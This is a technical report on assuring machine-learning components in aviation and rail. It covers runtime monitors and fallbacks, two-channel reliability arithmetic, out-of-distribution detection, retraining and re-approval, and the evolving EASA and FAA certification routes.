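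The credit given for a proof ought to depend on the property proved. If developers prove that the converted altitude network's output never exceeds the aircraft's limit in its operating domain, more tests of that property would add little. They could get the same protection, though, by proving a simple checker correct instead of the network. A proof that tiny changes to 10,000 pictures do not affect a network's answers should count as evidence of robustness, but it should not reduce the number of staged encounters needed to show how often a train's detector misses a person.

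## Limiting and monitoring a learned component in service

Developers who cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough can instead try to stop its mistakes from causing harm. A runtime monitor checks the component's output, or the state of the vehicle, while the component runs. When either reaches a limit, a simpler fallback takes over. The monitor and the fallback are usually conventional software, so developers can verify them with established methods and leave the learned component largely unverified.

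Engineers paired main controllers with separate safeguards before machine learning. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller is accompanied by a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Similarly, a nuclear reactor's independent protection system can shut the reactor down whatever the ordinary controls are doing.

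### Steps and timing

The standards body ASTM sets out the architecture for aircraft in standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It had drones in mind, though the practice may also suit crewed aircraft. The sequence is:

1. An input manager checks that the incoming data are in range and consistent with each other.
2. The safety monitor compares the component's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
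3. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function.
4. A switch replaces the component's output with the fallback's.
5. Once the component behaves acceptably again, the monitor may return control to it.

The safe region extends past the threshold to an outer limit. If the aircraft crosses that limit, the arrangement has failed, so the threshold has to leave enough room for the recovery.

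Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres above the ground and cannot descend faster than 10 m/s. The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to notice a problem, and the switch and fallback need another 0.3 seconds to act. The drone can descend 5 metres in those 0.5 seconds. The fallback then slows the descent at 5 m/s², so the drone can descend another v²/2a = 10 metres before it stops descending. The switching threshold must therefore be at least 65 metres, or 70 if the height sensor can be wrong by 5 metres. A monitor that ran only once every 1.4 seconds could add another 14 metres. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

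They must also work out where the arrangement can protect the aircraft at all. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the conditions in which each monitor works, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those in which each fallback works, the covered region is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

At least one monitor and at least one fallback must work at every point. If the only fallback is a climb that needs 30 metres of height, the aircraft has no usable fallback below 30 metres, however good the monitor is.

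Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. A level A function therefore needs a level A monitor and fallback. One of the standard's examples is a learned autopilot with conventional software as its first fallback and the pilot as its second. Another is a system already fitted to F-16 fighters, in which the pilot is the unproved component. The system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it after the recovery.

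The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be used all the time. Usually the backup is safe because it abandons the task, by stopping the train, climbing away from the runway or ending the flight. If it could do the whole job equally well, there would be little reason to install the learned component.

### Checking a component that interprets pictures

The drone's monitor works because it can measure height without the learned component. A monitor for an obstacle detector has no such simple measurement. Jackson and colleagues argue that it must be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and catch real dangers, and that these properties are hard to combine. Their example is a car with a laser scanner in falling snow. A monitor that brakes whenever a few laser points come back from nearby will stop the car for snowflakes, but one that waits for many points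 may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles may be too complicated to verify.

Their solution uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main software selects laser readings that show a clear path and passes them to the monitor. The sensor signs the readings digitally, so the main software cannot alter them. The monitor checks that every measured point is beyond the stopping distance and that the points are close enough together to leave no large gap. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that selects the readings, and the researchers proved the monitor correct by hand.

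In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, confetti used in place of snow did not trigger the monitor. Plastic cables stood in for fallen branches, and when the main software wrongly discarded the readings from them, the resulting gap triggered the monitor. However, the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a tall but very thin object.

### CLEARSY's railway proof of concept

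CLEARSY, a French safety software company, applied this idea to trains in a study directed by the International Union of Railways. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a system that reports how far ahead the track is clear.

A neural network uses an image from one front camera to propose the path of the track. A conventional program, the safety controller, then searches for the edges of the rails in an image from a second camera, but only along the proposed path. It uses the camera's geometry to check that the edges are 1,435 millimetres apart, the standard distance between rails, and stay parallel through curves. It also rejects paths with turns or slopes that a railway could not have. If the path passes, the controller calculates the distance to its end. Otherwise it reports a free distance of zero.

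CLEARSY trained the network from scratch on 650 pictures from a train simulator game, and it was about 90% accurate. That is far too low for a detector working alone, but here a badly wrong path should fail the check and cause an unnecessary stop. The second camera also protects against camera faults, because the two views match only if both cameras work and point the right way.

The safety argument has to show only that the reported distance never exceeds the actual free distance. This holds if an accepted path is free track, the geometrical formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the code reliably. According to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety therefore depends only on the controller, and nobody has to justify what happens inside the network.

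The formulas, code and hardware are familiar engineering problems, but the claim that an accepted path is free is doubtful. Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart. But on a straight line, a person lying lengthwise between the rails hides neither of them, and nor does someone standing just outside a rail, where the train would still hit them. In either case, the controller could work perfectly and still report that the track was free. It establishes only that both rails are visible up to a certain distance, which is useful for detecting lorries and large fallen trees but does not prove that the track is free. CLEARSY built the system as a demonstration, and its cameras had no zoom, so the distances were inaccurate. A real product would combine several kinds of sensor.

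A check can also make a system less safe if rejecting an answer is not the safe choice. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, used conventional image processing to check the signs that a network detected. The check removed many false detections and few correct ones. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then tested such a checker in a simulated shunting yard, with 500 runs for each design. When the train used a map of known signal positions, 82.8% of runs were safe. Adding the checker eliminated the false detections but lowered the share of safe runs to 63.0%, because the checker sometimes rejected a correctly detected stop signal and the train ran past it. In CLEARSY's design, by contrast, a rejection stops the train.

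### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose a train has two obstacle detectors, and each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog. If p is the probability of a miss and β is the shared fraction,

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

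The result is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

If each detector in a pair misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the pair will miss no more than about 2 in a million only if at most 1 in 1,000 of those misses has a shared cause. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 misses with no shared cause among them, which would take 3 million obstacles. The same number of obstacles would be enough to test the pair directly against a target of 1 miss in a million. Testing the detectors separately therefore saves work only if the designers have some other good reason to believe that the failures are independent.

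Using different kinds of sensor helps, but two detectors can still fail together if they share a dirty window, a power supply or an incorrect definition of an obstacle. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends analysing such common causes and considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the monitor, because it could make the monitor's behaviour unverifiable.

A very simple checker allows a better argument. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair in which one channel has a known failure rate and the other may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. If the first fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the second is imperfect, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000 demands. The two channels' failures don't have to be independent, because a perfect channel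 never fails. But to be perfect, a channel needs a correct premise as well as correct code, so the person lying between the rails would count against CLEARSY's controller. The assessor must also allow for the possibility that both figures rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor tries to recognise inputs that the component probably cannot handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that finds runways:

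- The operating domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within stated limits.
- The picture monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. It rejects pictures with values that were extreme or absent in the training data.
- The internal monitor records the range of values inside the network when it answers correctly, and rejects answers that come with values outside that range.

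The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The table is based on the published results.

| Monitor | Share of all pictures rejected | Share rejected although the network was right | Share of network errors caught | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
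| Operating domain | 20.5% | 15.9% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Picture | 19.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 10.6% | 6.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 48% | 17.7% |

These results are poor. The three monitors together caught only 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of the pictures at random would catch about 41%. Only the internal monitor did clearly better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the operating domain monitor, which is supposed to enforce the limits even where the network is right.

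The picture monitor did better when the researchers degraded the pictures. In the heaviest artificial fog, it caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected nearly every picture. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the pictures, and the monitor caught only 16% of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

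A learned monitor also has the same verification problem as the component it checks. Its limits come from data, so an assessor must ask whether the data were representative and whether the limits will hold in service. Measuring how often it misses unfamiliar inputs would require a representative sample of them, which nobody knows how to assemble. The operating domain monitor is easier to justify because it applies written rules to measurements, but it can't catch the network's errors inside the domain.

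A more promising method checks whether the parts of an answer agree with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts a check from satellite navigation. The network marks several points on the runway, and conventional software calculates how well they fit a single aircraft position. When the researchers simulated a 184-metre error at the far end of the runway, the poor fit distinguished these cases from normal ones. The check doesn't need examples of unfamiliar pictures. However, if all the points were wrong in a consistent way, they could still fit an incorrect position well.

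### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that rejects everything is safe but useless. Suppose a train's monitor checks ten pictures a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000. If every rejection stops the train, it will stop needlessly about every 2.8 hours. If the train meets a real obstacle once in 10,000 hours, it will make 3,600 false stops for each real one, and staff would soon expect every alarm to be false.

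Designers can require several rejections in a row. Waiting for five more pictures takes half a second, during which a train at 80 km/h travels 11 metres. In the earlier example, the train needed 280 metres to stop and had a clear view of 300, so the wait would use more than half of the 20-metre margin. Waiting also helps little against low sun or a dirty lens, which can affect many pictures in a row.

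ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the component and the fallback. It also warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed component, which is sensible because every error the monitor catches still causes an interruption.

Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a Dutch trial in which a train completed 49 GoA4 runs in 2025, covering about 392 kilometres. Remote drivers in Utrecht provided a fallback, and a safety driver stayed on board. The weather was mostly dry or mildly wet, and most runs were in daylight. Even if none of the runs had included a needless stop, the trial would show with 95% confidence only that such stops affect fewer than about 6% of runs in those conditions, a bound far too weak for a busy line.

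### Watching for change after approval

Once the system is in service, the operating organisation must check whether it still works as the tests predicted. This is difficult because nobody labels the images it processes. If an obstacle detector misses something and the train happens not to hit it, there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

The recordings therefore need to include randomly chosen ordinary journeys as well as alarms and incidents. Each should contain the raw input, the component's output and version, and the time of any switch to the fallback. People can then label a sample with the correct outputs. Sometimes later data makes labelling unnecessary, as when an aircraft lands and its recorded track shows where the runway was.

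Drift is a gradual change in a component's inputs or performance. Suppose the monitor normally intervenes on 2% of a railway's 5,000 monthly journeys, or about 100 times, with random variation of roughly 10 either way. A month with 150 interventions would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The detector might have become worse, but the cause could also be a dirty camera, new lighting or a fault in the monitor. Engineers would have to inspect the recordings to find out.

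After an incident, investigators can run the frozen component again on the recorded input and should get nearly the same output. They can change the brightness or remove an object from the image to see what affects the output, and use the development records to trace the component back to its training data. They also need to find out why the monitor did not intervene. If developers add the incident to the training data, they need new examples of the same situation to test the new version.

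The FAA expects developers to consider, before approval, the conditions the component will meet throughout the product's life. Engineers can then use in-service data to find problems quickly and decide how urgently to correct them.

### Retraining and approval again

According to Vardal (2024), when a monitor detects a significant change, engineers should assess its effect, retrain the model, rebuild the monitor, repeat part of the assurance work and update the safety case. Rebuilding the monitor is easy to overlook, but the internal monitor in the runway test, for example, used ranges recorded from one network, and those ranges may not apply to a retrained one.

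Even a monitor with its own sensor can become less effective when the component it checks is trained further. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned driver and a separate laser-based monitor that could brake. They found that further training could make the driver safer on its own but the car less safe overall. Suppose the old driver causes 100 dangerous situations in a million kilometres and the monitor resolves 99% of them, which leaves one crash. If the new driver causes only 20 over the same distance, but these are harder for the monitor and it resolves only 90% of them, there are two crashes.

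This conflicts with one attraction of F3269, that developers can update the learned component after certification with little change to the approval. Whether this is possible depends on how they justified the monitor. If they proved that the fallback keeps the drone above 50 metres whatever the component commands, the proof still holds after retraining. If they relied on tests in which the monitor caught 99% of dangerous situations, they have to measure that rate again with the new version.

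The FAA wants the effort spent on assuring each new version to match the risk and the revision. Under the general US rules for aircraft design changes, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. Retrained networks are hard to classify this way because a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects. *Transfer Assurance* says that current practice would therefore require a full assessment and a new safety case, and argues that the effort should be proportionate to the change.

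A reasonable compromise would be to repeat every check that a computer can run with little effort, including all the old tests and proofs, and to collect new test data for the conditions that prompted the update. Developers could keep the hazard analysis and the evidence about unchanged hardware and code. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still lists real-time monitoring among the subjects that need more work.

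American nuclear plants have a different route, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). It lets the utility decide whether a change to the plant needs the NRC's approval in advance. In the rule's long-standing form, the utility needs a licence amendment if the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria:

- more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed
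- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- the possibility of a new type of accident
- the possibility of a malfunction with a result not already analysed
- a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release that the change would exceed or alter
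- a departure from the methods of calculation in the safety analysis

If none of these applies, the utility can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Retraining a model that only helps to plan pump maintenance would probably not need an amendment, provided the safety analysis does not rely on the model. Retraining a component that controls the flow of water to the steam generators would be much harder to judge. The utility would have to decide whether retraining made a malfunction more than minimally more likely, without a reliable estimate of how often the old version would malfunction. It would also have to consider whether two controllers running the same new network could fail together in a way that nobody had analysed. If the plant's independent protection system limits the consequences whatever the network does, the utility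 can answer some of these questions with an analysis that retraining does not change.

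## Getting approval in aviation

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned components, so each applicant has to agree with the authority on what evidence will count. EASA wrote general guidance first and is now turning it into regulation. The FAA began with individual products and plans to generalise from them later. A company that wants to sell the same equipment in Europe and the United States has to satisfy both authorities.

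### The European route

When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules did not foresee, EASA can impose an extra requirement on that project, called a special condition. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is the special condition for learned components. The three-page document supplements two clauses of the specifications for small aeroplanes and cites EASA's first concept paper as advisory material. The concept papers have no legal force themselves, but an applicant working under a special condition can hardly ignore them. EASA reports that it already applies the first two papers to certification projects in this way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicants include several aircraft and equipment makers.

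EASA is writing the permanent rules in two parts. The first is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA drafted in response to the AI Act. It contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses as of September.

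The second proposal will write the general specifications into the rules for each aviation domain. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year, but in September the proposal had not yet come out. Until both parts are in force, a company with a cockpit aid that uses machine learning needs a special condition.

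EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and symbols. It is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current AI roadmap. But EASA's terms of reference for the new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which stops at Level 2 and concentrates on supervised learning. The rules in preparation therefore do not clearly cover a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

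### What an applicant must show in Europe

NASA slides from 2021 list four themes in EASA's first guidance: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation. The current version, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is 283 pages long and arranges the material a little differently, with a separate part on human factors.

For the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the system and its users, sets the system's level on EASA's scale, and assesses safety, security and ethics. The FAA leaves ethics out of its plans, but some ethical problems are also safety problems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The FAA would treat that as a safety problem, because the system has to work for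 every pilot.

Learning assurance, the W-shaped process described earlier, takes most of the effort. If the applicant wants credit for the training software, for instance by claiming that it reliably produces a good model, that software needs its own qualification. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model. If the onboard computer later changes, the approval does not carry over automatically, and the applicant has to work out which objectives to meet again.

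EASA's objective that applicants provide quantified bounds on how well the model generalises is very hard to meet, and MLEAP's results for deep networks were inconclusive. An applicant with a small network and a few numerical inputs may be able to comply, but one with a large network that processes camera images will probably have to offer a bound based on test data and persuade EASA that the data represent the operating domain.

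Explainability has two audiences. Engineers and assessors need to trace and justify the model's behaviour, perhaps with heat maps that mark the parts of an image that influenced an answer. Operators need explanations while they are using the system, in time to act on them. EASA also wants recordings from service, so that the applicant can monitor the system's safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

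Safety risk mitigation covers whatever the other themes leave uncertain. If nobody can fully explain how a model works, EASA expects further measures to limit the remaining risk, such as a runtime monitor. This is true of large neural networks, so most applicants with camera systems will need such measures.

### The American route

The FAA's rules for aircraft systems require that a system perform its intended function and that its designer reduce the risk from its failures to an acceptable level. These rules do not depend on the technology, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for frozen models. However, there is no accepted way to show that a learned component meets them. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a July 2024 web page on machine learning, states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

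The FAA fills this gap with issue papers. An issue paper applies to one project and records a question that the usual guidance does not answer, the positions of the applicant and the FAA, and the method of compliance they agree on. The FAA wants to collect several of these agreements, find what they have in common and then publish general guidance, starting with the functions whose failure matters least.

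It also recommends that developers gain experience on aircraft whose failure would endanger fewer people. Level D may be appropriate for a system that could make a small drone lose control, whereas the same failure in an airliner would require level A. A developer could therefore fly a learned controller on drones long before anyone would accept it in an airliner.

Much of the timetable in the July 2024 roadmap has passed, and it is unclear how much the FAA has delivered. The table gives the last reported status of each document.

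| Document | Purpose | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition | Applies EASA's guidance to individual projects | Final since April 2022 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and further techniques | Draft; comments closed August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications | Comments closed March 2026; responses pending in September |
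| Second EASA proposal | Rules for each domain | Not yet published in September 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Version I, July 2024 |
| FAA policy statement and policy memo | Tell applicants to disclose AI early, and what to discuss | Drafts due late 2024; unclear whether issued |
| FAA certification position papers | Settled policy for particular uses | Due early 2026; unclear whether issued |
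| FAA advisory circulars | General guidance, agreed with other authorities | No date set |

The FAA estimated in 2024 that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. That looks optimistic, because the joint industry standard for the less critical levels C and D is still a draft.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

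The best-documented American case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing. Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Collins chose the function because it was easy. Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel that the function offered no new capability and that the aim was to test the route to certification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Although the function is only at level D, Collins and the FAA worked on it for more than a year.

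Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, purpose and operating domain. It explained where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings Collins used in training. It also gave test results to show that the network was accurate and reliable enough for its task.

The FAA assessed all this within its existing framework. The two sides then agreed on how these new kinds of evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

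Collins could not give the network a lower assurance level on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to caution, saying that a learned component must meet the same safety benchmarks as a conventional one until the FAA has more experience. EASA has the same policy. A lower level would also have defeated the purpose in this case, because the only level below D is E, which requires no evidence.

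The approved issue paper settles a method of compliance but does not by itself approve a product for sale. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that airlines are flying with the network. They also give no error figures or test sizes, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the agreed evidence was.

The case is also a limited precedent, because it has advantages that a camera for spotting other aircraft lacks. The original algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test cases as Collins wants, so nobody has to label them by hand. The inputs are a few quantities such as weight and wind, so engineers can check whether the data cover them. And structural coverage, which makes little sense for a network, becomes compulsory in conventional software only at level C.

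### PilotEye and the first European approvals

PilotEye, one such camera system, watches the sky ahead of a small aeroplane and warns the pilot of birds, gliders, parachutes and other aircraft, including those that do not transmit their position. Daedalean, the company behind the runway guidance project, developed it with the avionics maker Avidyne.

Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the work at the same time. The system is at level C, EASA's current limit.

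The expected date for PilotEye's certification kept slipping. Daedalean first aimed for 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. By June 2025, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), the target was the end of that year and PilotEye had passed two of its four audits. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, gave the same target in an interview with Scerri (2025), *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, and said the company had developed a certification method with both authorities.

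The authority usually reviews the plans in the first of these audits, the development work in the second, verification in the third and the finished product in the fourth. PilotEye had therefore passed the reviews of Daedalean's plans and development work. The third audit was due to begin in the summer of 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American association of private pilots. When the article appeared, no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

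In January 2026, Destinus (2026), a European maker of drones and missiles, announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It promised to continue the civil work, but most of the announcement concerns weapons and military drones, and Gouverneur now runs the group's military programmes. The announcement also describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" without naming a certificate or an authority, which seems to be loose wording in a company profile.

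No approval of PilotEye appears to have been announced by December 2026. The delay might come from the verification evidence, the regulators' caution or the new owner's priorities, but there is too little public information to tell which. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal European approvals of learned components by the end of 2025, and there is no public sign of those either. EASA could have approved a minor function without publicity, but no camera system at level C seems to have passed the whole process yet.

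### Evidence about the process or the model

The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was supposed to give both authorities a common method. Both helped write it, but both have reservations. EASA mainly worries that it will arrive too late for the new European rules. The FAA objects that it emphasizes how developers build a model rather than how the installed model performs.

Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, gives the reasoning in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). Engineers derive a component's requirements from the system around it, regardless of how the developer builds the component, so the checks on those requirements should not depend on the method either. Pham makes the writers of the training software responsible for learning assurance, the model's developers responsible for its behaviour, and the applicant responsible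 for the safety of the whole aircraft. His idea of learning assurance is much narrower than EASA's, which also covers the data and the tests.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics, listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that applicants should turn into requirements and then measure. The last column gives example questions for an altitude network, which do not come from Collins or the FAA.

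| Characteristic | Meaning | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Does the network reproduce the original algorithm's altitudes? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What does it suggest for an aircraft heavier than any in the data? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | How far off is it, on average, on new flights? |
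| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How sure are we that the error stays below 1,000 feet? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes a little | Does one extra knot of headwind alter the suggestion? |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Are there heavy aircraft in strong headwinds? |

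The FAA has not set general thresholds for these, so each applicant must use judgement to propose its own. Aircraft cruise at fixed levels, so near the boundary between two levels, one extra knot of wind may correctly change the suggested altitude by 2,000 feet, as it would with the original algorithm. A simple limit on how much the output can change after a small change in input would therefore reject a correct network.

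The definition of unintended behaviour is also odd. If it covers only behaviour outside the operating domain, a camera that misses a glider on a clear day is showing intended behaviour with an error. The applicant would have to catch such misses when assessing expected error, where an average can hide them. EASA's demand that applicants analyse the data and the failures in different parts of the domain is more useful for finding them.

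The FAA does not ask for a measured failure rate for ordinary software. Treating machine learning differently is justified, because learning assurance lacks the service record that supports the conventional process.

But the FAA and EASA are closer than the argument suggests. EASA also demands measured performance on independent data. Data completeness, the last item on the FAA's list, is a property of the development data, so testing the finished model cannot establish it. As the runway guidance project showed, an assessor can learn little from an error figure without knowing how the developers divided their data. The FAA is right to insist on measurements, but to interpret them it will need much of the documentation that EASA requires.

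Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that having to produce two separate sets of evidence could make some products too expensive for applicants to develop. They want the authorities to accept each other's findings under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union. They also want the authorities to run joint pilot projects, as PilotEye in effect was.

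### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also exploring a third way to organise the evidence, which would replace a fixed list of development activities with an argument about the product. The argument has to establish three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the stated behaviour is what the aircraft and its users actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as stated in all foreseeable operating conditions.
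- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the stated behaviour causes no unacceptable harm.

The applicant breaks each property into smaller claims and supports each claim with evidence, much as in a safety case. The more serious a failure would be, the stronger the argument has to be. This approach suits machine learning because the applicant does not have to treat a model's weights as lines of code.

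Paul and colleagues first tried the method on a level D function and then, for the FAA, on a hypothetical level A system. In the level A system, three cameras on the nose and wings film the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the flight management system and autopilot steer it straight. The researchers considered one version that a pilot can override and another with no human involved.

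For this system, the intent argument must show that the requirements cover every runway the aircraft will use and every condition it will land in. The correctness argument must show that the position errors stay small enough in those conditions. The errors were large at night in the researchers' own tests, which would count heavily against the correctness argument. Adding a second or third camera to the aircraft may not help, because darkness would affect them all.

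Innocuity is the hardest property to show. A network might have learned to follow tyre marks instead of the centre line, and this would not be obvious from its weights. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and wants research on the kinds of unexpected behaviour that learned systems show, so that designers know what to guard against.

The researchers conclude that the approach is promising but needs more work. They chose their example partly for convenience. When they scored four candidates, they gave ease of publishing the results a weight of 9 and safety criticality a weight of 1. They then assumed level A so that the analysis would be rigorous. The result is a worked example of the reasoning a level A application would need, but it is not FAA policy or evidence that any network could pass.

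A structured argument can also look more complete than it is. If a claim about foreseeable conditions leaves out wet runways, the conclusion may be wrong even if all the supporting argument and evidence is sound. An assessor using this method needs to know at least as much about the subject as one working from a checklist.

### Industry's case for small steps

American manufacturers prefer the FAA's approach. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* asks regulators to judge the whole system rather than the model inside it, to start with low-criticality functions, and to write new rules only where existing ones leave a gap. It also argues that a learned component should not face stricter safety requirements than a conventional one that does the same job.

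Machine learning should meet the same safety target as ordinary code, because a failure is equally dangerous to passengers whichever one causes it. The evidence needed to show that it meets the target can differ. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Manufacturers may see these as an extra burden, but the added work replaces the traceability and coverage evidence that a neural network cannot provide.

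Ford made a similar argument on the panel that Evans reports. He said pilots do not care whether a function uses a neural network, only that it works and alerts them if it fails. This is reasonable for failures the system can detect. But a network may give a wrong output with high confidence and no alert, and a pilot who knows where this tends to happen is more likely to notice.

Another panellist, Jon Damush of uAvionix, wanted regulators to accept more simulation because physical testing cannot keep pace with the technology. Damush described an earlier programme that flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a detection system. If these had been independent test encounters with no misses, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than about 1 aircraft in 5,700. Even that modest claim would have required a great deal of flying, and the developers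 could not make it because they used the encounters for training. Damush has a point about the burden of flight tests, but simulation brings the problems of realism discussed earlier.

Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, said that only three functions in Joby's automation use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. For each, the company has to prove that its training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry that the aircraft will meet. He thought this difficult but manageable with enough rigour and documentation.

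The strongest reason to go in small steps is that regulators learn what evidence looks like before they write rules about it. The Collins agreement produced a concrete method, while EASA's far more detailed guidance has not yet led to any announced approval. But regulators learn little about cameras from working with an altitude adviser. And if issue papers stay between the FAA and one applicant, the next company can't learn from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest publishing more detail for common uses, which would make the American approach much more useful.

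### Air traffic control

Air traffic control equipment does not need an airworthiness certificate because it stays on the ground. In the United States, the FAA both regulates aviation and runs the air traffic control system, so it buys and uses new control-centre tools and also accepts their safety assessments.

The same technical problems arise in ground systems. In a research plan for the national airspace system, the FAA acknowledges that its software assurance practices do not account for how a system learns from data. These practices also rely on detailed traceability and repeatable tests, which the FAA describes as inappropriate or infeasible for many AI technologies. It proposes research in three steps to close these gaps.

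Europe separates the roles more clearly. Under rules from 2023, EASA certifies the equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart or to talk to pilots, while makers of much of the navigation and surveillance equipment declare compliance themselves. The organisation that runs the control centre must then assess whether the equipment is safe to introduce at its own site, and its supervising authority may review that assessment.

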